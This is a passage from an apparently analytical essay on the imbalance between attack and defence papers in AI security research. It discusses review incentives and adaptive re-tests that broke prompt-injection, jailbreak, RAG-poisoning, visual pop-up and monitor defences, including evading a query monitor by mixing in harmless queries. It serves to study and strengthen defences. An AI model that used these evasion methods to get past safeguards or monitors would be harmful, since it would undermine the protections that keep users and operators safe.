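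Selecting the most important papers from a larger set probably favours attack papers. The clearest numbers come from outside AI. Waterpeace and Ivanov (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the security of transaction systems such as databases, payment cards and blockchains. They classified 163 papers, then chose 41 based on foundational work, high citation counts or leading venues, novelty, and a spread of subjects and periods.

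| Main focus | All 163 papers | The 41 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 56 (34%) | 19 (46%) |
| Defence | 70 (43%) | 13 (32%) |
| Vulnerability | 35 (21%) | 9 (22%) |
| General | 2 (1%) | 0 |

The full set had 0.80 attack papers per defence paper, and the selection had 1.46. Waterpeace and Ivanov attribute the shift to the greater novelty and impact of papers that reveal new kinds of threat. With only 41 papers selected, some of the shift could be chance, and people who write AI surveys may choose differently. But survey writers in any field look for novelty and impact, so a count based on the papers they cite will probably overrepresent attacks. The ratio also depends on how vulnerability papers are classified. Zhang's definition of an attack paper includes papers that identify a way to exploit a weakness, so some or all vulnerability papers would count as attacks. If all did, the ratio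 would be 1.3 before selection and 2.2 after it.

Labelling each paper by its main contribution can raise or lower the ratio. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) avoided this by using a third label, classing 54% of its papers as attack, 35% as defence and 11% as both. The ratio would be 1.17 attack papers per defence paper if the last group were all counted as defence, and 1.86 if it were all counted as attack. Counting the group on both sides gives 1.41.

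Many papers fit neither label. Of the 50 works on AI agents in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), 11 are attack papers, 12 are defence papers, ten are benchmarks, and the rest are surveys, audits and other work. A count like Zhang's would leave out more than half of the collection and give a ratio of attack to defence papers close to 1. Security benchmarks often show how easily agents fail, so one could reasonably count them as attack papers, which would raise the ratio to 21 to 12, or 1.75.

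The bias from unpublished industry work is the hardest to measure. Companies that run large models have good reasons to keep their protections secret, so published papers understate how much defence work exists. Zhang cites a review of model theft from phones and other devices by Nayan and colleagues, who knew of no industry defences against several of the threats. Secrecy makes the published ratio a poor guide to all attack and defence work, though it doesn't distort a count of published research. Adding unpublished defences alone wouldn't correct the ratio, because companies also don't publish every successful attack they find when testing their own models, and criminals don't publish theirs.

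### What a sound count would need

Counting papers directly would be better than counting those that surveys cite, but the literature is large enough that this takes some planning. To build a test set, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) used an automatic filter that found just over 10,000 papers possibly related to adversarial examples. Some of these would be false matches, but Zhang's 1,162 papers, which also cover several other subjects, are still a small part of the field.

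In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for methodological mistakes in research on language models and security. They didn't count attacks and defences, but their method is a good example of how to do most of the work such a count requires. They started with every paper from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Searching for broad keywords such as "prompt" and "learning" produced more than 1,000 candidates, which they narrowed to 72 by reading the abstracts and sometimes the full text. Two reviewers then assessed each paper independently, using written guidelines that the team had tried out on a small subset. The reviewers discussed their disagreements and took the hardest cases to a larger group.

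An attack-to-defence count could use the same procedure, but it would need to cover machine-learning and vision conferences as well as security ones, and count preprints separately. Search terms that name threats should also name the matching protections. Each paper should be able to carry both labels, and the rules for alignment training, benchmarks and privacy methods should be fixed before the count starts. The results should give the number of papers by subject and publication year, so that readers can work out the ratio under a different rule.

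A random sample of 1,000 attack and defence papers, drawn from a complete list, would be enough to estimate a 60% attack share to within about three percentage points without labelling the whole field. Labelling errors would add to this uncertainty, so the researchers should also report how often the reviewers agreed. Zhang gives no such figure. Silva compared the labels with those of a second language model, and the two models chose the same broad group of subjects for 85% of the papers checked.

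Even a perfect count would measure attention rather than risk, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their own count. They attribute the many papers on attacking robots' perception and actions partly to the popularity of models that turn images and instructions into movement, and partly to the fact that numerical tests for them are relatively easy to build. Neglected subjects such as long-term memory and cloud services could matter a lot in robots that companies deploy. A count also doesn't measure how much each paper matters, since a single restriction on what an agent may do can block many published attacks at once.

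The ratio can also fail to reflect a neglected danger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) arranges threats to agents in a grid of 28 cells, by system layer and timescale. It finds that defence research follows attack research rather than the severity of the threat. Seven cells have no defences. Three of these contain four attack papers between them, which raise the ratio slightly. The other four contain no attacks either, so they do not affect the ratio, however serious the threats may be.

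## Why attacks are easier to publish than defences

Zhang proposes six reasons why attack papers outnumber defence papers. Attacks are more easily accepted as new, tested less strictly and easier to present as a clear story. They also keep their prestige longer and require fewer resources. Finally, companies keep many of their defences private. All six reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited to individual cases and remarks in other surveys. No causal study has separated their effects, so how much each one matters is largely a matter of judgement.

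### "Some" claims and "all" claims

An attack paper needs only one working example to prove that a system can be broken. A defence paper implies that no input allowed by its threat model will break the system, and failed attacks can't prove this unless they cover every allowed input.

Suppose 20 independent attack strategies each have a 10% chance of breaking a new defence. The defence has about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of surviving them all, so someone who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of finding an attack to publish. A defender who has time to try only five has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of finding no weakness, but the defence then has only a 21% chance ($0.9^{15}$) of surviving the other 15. The defender can therefore honestly report that every attack tested failed, even though at least one of the untested attacks would probably succeed. The defence would have an even chance or better of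 surviving all 20 only if each strategy had no more than about a 3.4% chance of breaking it.

Real attack strategies aren't independent. If they all exploit the same weakness, they succeed or fail together, and the defence's chance of surviving all of them could be as high as 90%. But attackers can also read the paper and design a twenty-first strategy against that defence.

A defender's claim is also harder to meet when the threat model allows the attacker more. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that research on adversarial examples has made it needlessly hard by giving the attacker free and unlimited access to the model. It tested Blacklight, a monitor that looks for suspiciously similar queries, on an adversarially trained image classifier. Blacklight caught 87 of 100 runs of a black-box attack before they succeeded, and 93 of 100 runs of a white-box attack. Attackers who mixed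 in enough harmless queries got through almost every time, but they needed more queries and had to guess how far back the monitor's memory went. The monitor fails as protection against all attackers, but it may still be worth having because it slows attackers down and warns the operator. Reviewers who ask only whether a defence can be beaten will miss these benefits.

Logic can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio of attack to defence papers varies by venue and over time, while the logic stays the same. Attack papers dominate at the leading security conferences but not at the main machine-learning ones. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues described the amount of defence work on adversarial examples as extremely large, and noted that existing attacks had defeated many of the defences without modification. Proving robustness was no easier then, so reviewers were probably accepting weaker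 tests.

### Novelty

Reviewers at security conferences care a great deal about novelty. *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports how 21 people who had served on the programme committees of leading security conferences said they judge papers. Nineteen mentioned novelty, nine correctness and three practicality. Their ideas of novelty varied a lot, from a new problem or method to something merely surprising.

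Zhang argues that this standard is easier for attacks to meet. Each new model or interface is a new target, and showing that a known technique works on it can be enough for a paper. The release of the GPT models, for example, set off a surge of membership inference attacks on language models, many with weak evaluations. It is harder to present a known defence as a discovery when it is applied to a new model. But public interest in the GPT models could have produced the same surge without any bias among reviewers, since researchers of all kinds rushed to study them.

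Some researchers defend the emphasis on novelty. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), a paper on anonymised data, recommends that committees accept a novel and interesting attack even if it poses little risk, because it may inspire a dangerous one later. This is reasonable, since defenders want to learn of a weakness before criminals do. But a weak, original defence might also inspire a better one, and a committee that makes this exception only for attacks will accept more attacks.

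The written review criteria don't favour attacks. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists originality, relevance, scientific rigour, correctness and clarity as the criteria for every submission to its 2027 security conference. SIGSAC's *Call for Papers*, for ACM CCS, likewise applies one list of criteria, including practical importance and novelty, to all papers. Any advantage for attacks must come from how reviewers apply these criteria. Soneji's team asked about security papers in general, so their interviews don't show whether reviewers apply the criteria differently to attacks and defences.

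The need for novelty doesn't always keep defences from being published, either. Developers have published many concept-erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, and they evidently managed to present each as new enough.

### Review standards

The reviewers whom Soneji and colleagues interviewed gave 16 criteria for judging a paper but 52 reasons for rejecting one, and the reasons for rejection were more specific. Two reviewers thought that competition for places might lead reviewers to look for grounds to reject. This would probably hurt defence papers more, because they make more claims than attack papers and so give a hostile reviewer more to object to. A defence paper has to show that the method stops attacks, keeps the model accurate and doesn't use too many resources. Reviewers may also ask about privacy, since Zhang notes that improving robustness can weaken it.

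*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes two defence papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of one called its method "merely a clever version of gradient masking", meaning that it hid the information attackers use to search for adversarial examples but did not make the model more robust. The reviewer offered no attack that broke the method. A reviewer of the other paper told the researchers to follow the community's guidelines and test adaptive attacks. The researchers replied that they had already done so and asked how to design a stronger attack, but nobody answered.

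For contrast, the same critique examines an attack paper that USENIX Security published in 2023. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides a request for a patient's record among covering requests to avoid alerting a model that flags unusual access. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detection model, which hospital staff are unlikely to have. When the attacker knows only part of the access log, the success rate for the covering requests falls from 100% to 25%. Even then, the attacker is assumed to know of roughly 24,700 requests from one week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140.

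Three papers picked by critics can't establish a general double standard. The reviewers may have been right to be suspicious of the two defences, given how many earlier defences had failed. Reviewers also object to unrealistic attacks. The 52 grounds for rejection include leaving out the attack model and evaluating under convenient conditions. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, one reviewer's account of submissions to a leading security conference, criticises many papers for treating the threat model as a formality.

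Acceptance rates would be better evidence, but the published ones are hard to interpret. In *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) grouped the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 into 99 clusters by the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords. The cluster on black-box adversarial attacks had the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the whole conference.

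The cluster may be too small for its 53.33% acceptance rate to be strong evidence of a bias towards attacks. The analysis doesn't give its size, but the rate could come from eight acceptances out of 15 or 16 out of 30. If each paper had the usual chance of acceptance, a cluster of 15 would do at least this well about 2.5% of the time, so if all 99 clusters were that small, a couple would probably do so by luck. With 30 papers, luck would be a much less likely explanation. Some papers in the cluster may also be defences against black-box attacks.

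Wang and colleagues ranked the clusters by acceptance rate, and adversarial machine learning as a whole fell between reinforcement learning (31.58%) and the language model BERT (27.27%). Attack and defence papers together therefore did only slightly better than average. There is no separate rate for defences, so they cannot be compared with attacks.

### Cost

An attack on a commercial model may need only an account and some queries, while a defence often requires changing the model and checking that it still does its normal job. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a black-box attack on image classifiers needed an average of 63 queries to fool an ordinary model and 72 to fool an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a standard white-box attack from about 2% to 52%, but the defender had to retrain the model and justify a drop in accuracy on normal images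 from 93% to 83%.

Training a large language model is expensive, and a university group can't retrain a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Testing a defence is expensive too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that human attackers often outperform automated attacks against language-model defences, so a serious defence paper may need skilled people to spend time attacking the defence it proposes.

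Zhang cites a survey of hardware attacks that reconstruct a neural network from physical signals, such as a chip's power use. Researchers can carry out these attacks in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment, but defenders may have to redesign the chip to stop them. Universities can demonstrate such an attack more easily than they can build and maintain a product that prevents it.

The counts in *Safety at Scale* fit this explanation fairly well, since defences are most numerous relative to attacks for models that are cheap to obtain and modify, such as Stable Diffusion and CLIP. But open language models are also free to download, and attacks on language models still outnumber defences. Cost probably explains much of the imbalance for the biggest models, but it explains less in fields where everyone works on small ones.

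### Short-lived and private defences

Defence papers also carry the risk that someone will soon refute them. Zhang argues that readers tend to see a new vulnerability as a lasting insight into how models work and a defence as a temporary repair. Researchers who expect this have less reason to spend a year on a defence. Proofs offer some protection, but the methods that give meaningful guarantees for small models often don't scale to large ones.

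But a refuted defence can still be improved. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* gives the example of AI-Guardian, a published defence with serious flaws that its developers improved after working with the people who tested it. Attacks go out of date too, when a company patches its model or releases a new one. The original GCG has remained a standard test while few people use its many successors, which suggests that the first attack of its kind earns much more lasting prestige than later variants.

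Unlike the other causes, company secrecy mainly affects which defences become public, rather than how many exist. An outsider who breaks a company's filters may be able to publish the result at a conference, while a company that explains how its filters work may help attackers. The evidence for hidden defences is thin, though. Zhang's main example is the survey team who knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model theft, and there may have been none.

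Secrecy also affects who can do the research. An outsider can attack a closed system through its public interface, but can't easily add a defence to it or find out which part of it stopped an attack. As companies close more of their systems, they limit outside research on defences more than on attacks.

### Rando's argument about jailbreak papers

Javier Rando argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay for ICLR 2025, that much of this attack research no longer teaches the field anything. Rando compared it to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. The early jailbreak papers were useful because they showed that altered inputs could defeat a model's refusals. GCG and the methods that use one language model to attack another were also useful because they made large-scale attacks possible. After that, in Rando's account, researchers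 mostly competed for slightly higher success rates. A typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and uses a variation of it, often a new role-play scenario, to raise the success rate by about 5%.

Rando contrasted this with research on buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. The excess can overwrite neighbouring memory, including the return address, which determines what code runs next, and so let an attacker take control. According to *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, researchers didn't follow the classic article on this weakness, "Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit", with hundreds of academic papers on more overflows. The important later work either found a fundamentally new way to exploit overflows, such as reusing code already in memory, or defended against them. One defence,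 the stack canary, puts a known value next to the return address and stops the program if that value has changed. Another places code and data at random addresses, so attackers can't easily find what they need.

The comparison with buffer overflows shows that a security field can move on from repeating one kind of attack, but AI researchers may not be able to simply do the same. People who found an overflow could report it to a public catalogue of software flaws and get credit without writing an academic paper, while someone with a new jailbreak has fewer established places to report it. Engineers could also define an overflow exactly, which made general protections easier to design.

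Rando still supports publishing jailbreak papers that break a system its developers claim is robust, reveal a new type of vulnerability, or examine a new setting such as agents. Showing that a small change gets around a patch adds little, because researchers already know that the patch left the underlying weakness in place. The essay also asks for high standards in defence papers.

The version published on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies that Rando had collected from other researchers:

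- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help to enforce the standard. Rando agreed that self-assessment is hard, but thought that essays like this one could still encourage it, as could talking to outside colleagues early in a project.
- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepted this, but would rather they worked on more promising problems where possible.
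- The field may be making progress after all, since real systems have become harder to break. Rando agreed that they had, but attributed most of the gain to closed systems with many components. This protects users, but it makes it harder to find out whether anyone has solved the underlying problem.

The strongest reply to critics of me-too papers seems to be that a student may learn a lot from a minor jailbreak paper, even if the field learns almost nothing from it.

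Some measurements support the essay's main complaint. *An Interpretable N-Gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2025) compared popular attacks under the same limit on how unlikely the attack text could be, judged by how often short word sequences occur in ordinary writing. Success rates against modern safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search directly for effective text, such as GCG, clearly outperformed newer ones that rely on a language model. At least some of the apparent progress therefore came from comparing attacks under different conditions.

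The audit by Iyer and colleagues also found many variants of the same attacks, though it couldn't establish how many of the papers were redundant. Competition for higher scores explains why attack papers multiply once a benchmark exists, but not why they outnumber defence papers, because defenders can compete for scores too, as the concept-erasure papers show. One of the other causes must also contribute, most likely the little effort it takes to try another variant.

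### Evidence that could separate the causes

Zhang counts 2.1 attack papers per defence paper at security conferences. If researchers submitted equal numbers of each, reviewers would have to accept attack papers at about twice the rate of defence papers to produce this gap, for example 21% against 10%. A smaller bias against defences could explain the whole gap only if researchers also submitted fewer defence papers, which they might do because the work is expensive or difficult, or because they expect rejection.

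Authors' choice of conference may explain part of the difference between fields. Under the USENIX Security 2027 call for papers, machine-learning papers must matter to people who work on the security of computer systems, and the chairs may reject others without review. If earlier committees took a similar view, researchers with a new training method had good reason to send it to ICLR, while an attack on a deployed product fitted a security conference well. Security conferences would then publish a high share of attacks even if their reviewers were impartial.

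Researchers could test whether attacks are easier to publish than defences at ICLR by labelling security submissions as attack or defence and comparing their acceptance rates. The data already exist. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses a collection of 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025, with abstracts, reviewers' scores and decisions. The team found 77.1% of these submissions in a large index of papers, and the missing ones were mostly rejected papers that nobody had posted elsewhere. If reviewers reject more defences, some of those defences will never appear in a count of the literature.

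A lower acceptance rate for defences wouldn't prove bias, since the defence papers might be worse. Researchers would also need to compare papers of similar quality and check how often reviewers demand further tests from each side without naming a specific flaw. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) argues that decisions become subjective when a conference has more good papers than places, which is a reason to expect some bias by topic. Competition remains stiff, with ICLR accepting 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026. But subjective decisions could favour either attacks or defences.

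There is even less evidence on rewards and funding. USENIX runs WOOT, a conference for attack research, and *WOOT '26 Call for Papers* announced its 20th edition. USENIX also awards the Internet Defense Prize, which Meta has funded since 2014, for work on prevention and defence. Winners have to provide a working prototype, so even a prize meant to encourage defence requires more than a demonstration on paper. Comparing research grants for attack and defence projects would be more informative than either example.

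Evidence from ICLR can't explain the imbalance at security conferences, which is larger. Their committees keep submissions confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether defence papers are scarce because reviewers reject them or because few are submitted. The organisers could answer this without revealing individual papers by publishing the number of attack and defence submissions and the acceptance rate for each.

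## How published results hold up under stronger tests

Many defences stop nearly every attack in the paper that introduces them but stop very few once other researchers try to break them. This is usually because the original paper relied on a static test, which runs a fixed set of known attacks. Those attacks target earlier systems, so the test leaves out anything an attacker would try after learning about the new defence.

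*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a layered defence for a system that looks up documents before answering a question. The attacker plants documents that support a wrong answer. The standard version of this attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% of the time with it. In this version, each planted document begins with the question it targets. The first layer accounted for the whole improvement, and it relied on that feature. When the attacker left out the question and kept the rest of the text, the first layer blocked none of 500 documents, and success rates with and without the defence were within about six percentage points of each other.

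Developers can also accidentally make a static test too easy. They often use known attacks to build or train a defence, and if the test attacks are similar, a good score may only mean that the defence has learned to recognise those particular attacks.

### What an adaptive test requires

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small amount of information, such as a key, secret, but only if it's easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Adding the same hidden numbers to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker could find the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

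The tester also has to tailor the attack to the defence being tested. Running a well-known attack with its default settings isn't enough, because other researchers chose those settings to beat other defences. The tester should work out why existing attacks fail, then change them or design new ones to get around the obstacle.

Finally, a strong test needs an attacker with enough computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence doesn't provide real security if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat it in 24 hours. This is stricter than some products need, because few people would rent a cluster to get one forbidden answer. But it's a reasonable standard for a paper that claims its method is robust. Most papers on language models have tested against much weaker attackers.

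### The 2025 re-test of language-model defences

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, applied this standard to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

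| Family | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Filters | Protect AI | 90% |
| Filters | Model Armor | 90% |
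| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial |

The filter figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

Prompting defences add to or rearrange the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The kinds of attack that worked without these defences also worked against them. Defences that train the model did no better, probably because the developers used a fixed set of attacks for training. For image classifiers, adversarial training makes a model robust only when the developer searches for new attacks throughout training.

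Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like ordinary office messages, which a filter can't block without also blocking a lot of harmless text. PIGuard did best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent repeats an action from the first run, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted material, so MELON flags it. Attackers who knew how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time, but even those who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time.

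Spotlighting shows the clearest gap between static and adaptive tests, with attacks succeeding about 1% of the time in a static test and over 95% of the time when adaptive. However, the 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, which had a static attack success rate of only 5% on its own. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static rate was 30% with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so even a static test would have shown that Spotlighting did little for that model. Testing on a single well-protected model can make almost any added defence look effective.

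GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. The static attack never worked on it, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. With defences added, that rate ranged from 47% to 81%. The researchers expect that a larger search would break this model too, but they didn't run one.

The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents in 40 challenges. In each challenge, at least one person succeeded. Both the participants and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The participants together beat all of them, and the search beat 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 beat 75%.

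Most individual submissions failed, though. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the models. This is consistent with the other results, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But a "broken" defence may still stop most of the people who try to get past it, which is useful if failed attempts lead to a ban.

The 12 defences cover a wide range of techniques but aren't a random sample. The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. So the re-test is strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore an attack, but provides almost no evidence about defences that restrict what the agent can do.

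The original papers usually reported accurate numbers for the attacks they tried, but it was a mistake to treat those numbers as evidence about attackers in general. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several jailbreak defences with an attacker who targets each one, and describes its results as the outcome of a harder test rather than as corrections.

### Earlier re-tests of image classifiers

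Defences for image classifiers had also failed under stronger tests several years earlier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the record. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they tested. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR that year. Seven relied on hiding the gradient information that attackers use to find adversarial examples, and the team bypassed all seven.

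These failures changed how people tested defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and broke every one. For most of the 13, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. The team offered the developers its code or adversarial examples, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

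Many of the developers' adaptive tests had failed because they reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. Others had told the search to maximise a number that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. One of the 13 defences, k-Winners Take All, deliberately hid gradient information, although the 2018 re-test had exposed the weakness of this approach two years earlier.

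A paper can include an adaptive test and still be wrong about how well its defence works. A developer who has spent months on a defence may lack the skill or motivation to break it, and reviewers can't easily judge how hard the developer tried. Independent re-tests are therefore better evidence, though there are far fewer of them.

A few defences, notably adversarial training and certified defences, have held up under stronger tests, but their drawbacks keep them from solving the problem for large models.

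Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. That looks less certain now. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI research agents that devised attack algorithms for language models and outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in the comparison. Similar agents could probe each new defence for weaknesses, which would make it much easier for researchers who aren't expert attackers to run a decent adaptive test.

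### Defences that survived re-tests in 2026

The defences that have done best recently put the protection outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. That code could search for a specific secret, but nobody can write an equally simple check for harmful advice.

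Progent, which applies fixed rules to each action an agent wants to take, has also held up in a small test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that it cut the average success rate of prompt injection from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. The team used a single handwritten attack template and a fairly weak model, and noted that a stronger, optimised attack remains untested.

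A different kind of attack had more success against Progent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary prompt injection with attacks that corrupt the data an agent acts on. The ordinary attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time even without an added defence, so testing with those alone would have made every defence look excellent. The data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without Progent and 22.2% with it. Progent's rules stopped an attack only if they happened to restrict the data the attacker had changed.

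Only the strict version of CaMeL, which tracks where information came from even when it affects an action indirectly, blocked all of the data attacks. The normal version doesn't track indirect effects and let 23.1% through. In the tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL also stopped every attack when its policy checks were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, some injections got through.

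These results suggest, but don't yet prove, that restricting actions is harder to defeat than detecting attacks. Attackers have spent much less effort on systems that restrict actions than on filters and safety training. The most secure version so far is also one of the least useful.

### Vision-language and diffusion models

The effect of adaptation is less simple in tests on vision-language models. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that browse the web partly or entirely from screenshots. The attacker showed the agent a pop-up that looked like a routine notice but had a button leading to a malicious page or download. In each adaptive attack, the attacker had at most ten attempts to adjust the pop-up to the defence. These attacks had an average success rate of about 92% across 21 combinations of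 agent and defence.

Adaptation explains only a small part of this result, although it resembles the 2025 one. The fixed version of the pop-up had already fooled the undefended agents about 90% of the time, and most defences barely changed that rate. Several of them had nearly eliminated an older attack whose text was openly malicious, but they failed against the new pop-up because it looked innocent, even before anyone had tailored it to them.

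SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, is the clear exception. Against SnapGuard, the fixed attack succeeded 15.9% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 80.6% of the time for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which attackers can change by redesigning the page.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all of the fixed attacks, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from 1.1%. The test pages were also of the same kind as the training pages, and the attacker had no chance to respond to the retrained detector.

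For diffusion models, the main question is whether concept erasure actually removes the concept. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) notes that several attacks can recover supposedly erased concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested models after erasure with both text and other inputs, such as learned embeddings (lists of numbers that can stand in for a word). It concluded that current methods mainly break the link between words and images, so the model can often still draw the concept.

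How much of an erased concept remains in a model depends on the erasure method. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested erased objects and styles in two ways, including having the erased model finish pictures that the original model had begun. UCE, an older method, had a recovery rate of 42.7%, while the new method, HiRM-S, had 9.4% and 7.0% in the two tests. Anyone who has the original model doesn't need to attack the erased one, so the picture-finishing test measures what remains in the erased model more than it represents a realistic threat. Both attacks existed before HiRM-S, and nobody adapted them to it.

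The erasure method STEREO has withstood all existing attacks, according to *SuMa* (2025). But its image error, on the standard measure, is nearly double that of ordinary erasure methods. In the HiRM-S comparison, STEREO also lowered accuracy on unrelated concepts to about 52%, compared with 81% for HiRM-S. Like PIGuard and CaMeL, STEREO gained much of its extra protection by making the model worse at its normal work.

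### Inflated results in attack papers

Attack papers can overstate their results too, often by choosing conditions that suit the attacker. Zhang gives the example of attacks that reconstruct private data from the updates that devices send during shared training. These attacks tend to work best when an update comes from a single record, but devices usually combine many records in each update, which makes the individual records much harder to separate.

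Another of Zhang's examples is the surge of weakly tested membership inference attacks on language models. A test of such an attack compares records that were in the training data with records that weren't, and the two groups need to be alike in every other way. If the training records are all older than the others, for example, a program can separate the groups by looking for mentions of recent events. The program would appear to be a successful attack even if the model revealed nothing about its training data.

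The judge is often the weak point in jailbreak evaluations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five attacks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most clear refusals. Because refusals are easy to classify, this makes judges look worse than they are in general. But papers count the answers that a judge marks as harmful as successful attacks, so mistakes among them inflate the attack success rate.

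False positives are the biggest problem for attacks that make many attempts. The Best-of-N attack can try up to 10,000 variations of each request, and the usual scoring counts a success if the judge marks any answer as harmful. If only 25% of marked answers are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, one marked answer has a 25% chance of being a real success, while eight have a 90% chance of including at least one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for false positives. The correction could be too harsh, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed as safe, and some of those may have been real successes.

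These errors can also affect re-tests of defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated attacker could score well against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such cases. Automatic checks of an agent's behaviour are usually more reliable, but they can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* explains that in one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word. The benchmark counted this as a success because the quotation contained the attacker's phrase.

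### The audit of 72 papers

In December 2025, Evertz and colleagues published an audit of 72 language-model security papers that shows how common some of these mistakes are. They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The table shows how many papers had each pitfall listed.

| Pitfall | Clearly present | Including partly or likely present |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details about the model's exact version | 53 | 62 |
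| Test data that may have leaked into training | 15 | 47 |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | 14 | 34 |
| Inputs cut to fit the model's length limit | 14 | 24 |
| Results that depend on one fixed or inadequate prompt | 13 | 23 |
| Reliance on patterns unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
| Unchecked internet data used for training | 3 | 20 |
| Unchecked labels produced by a language model | 8 | 15 |
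| Training on text produced by language models | 10 | at least 10 |

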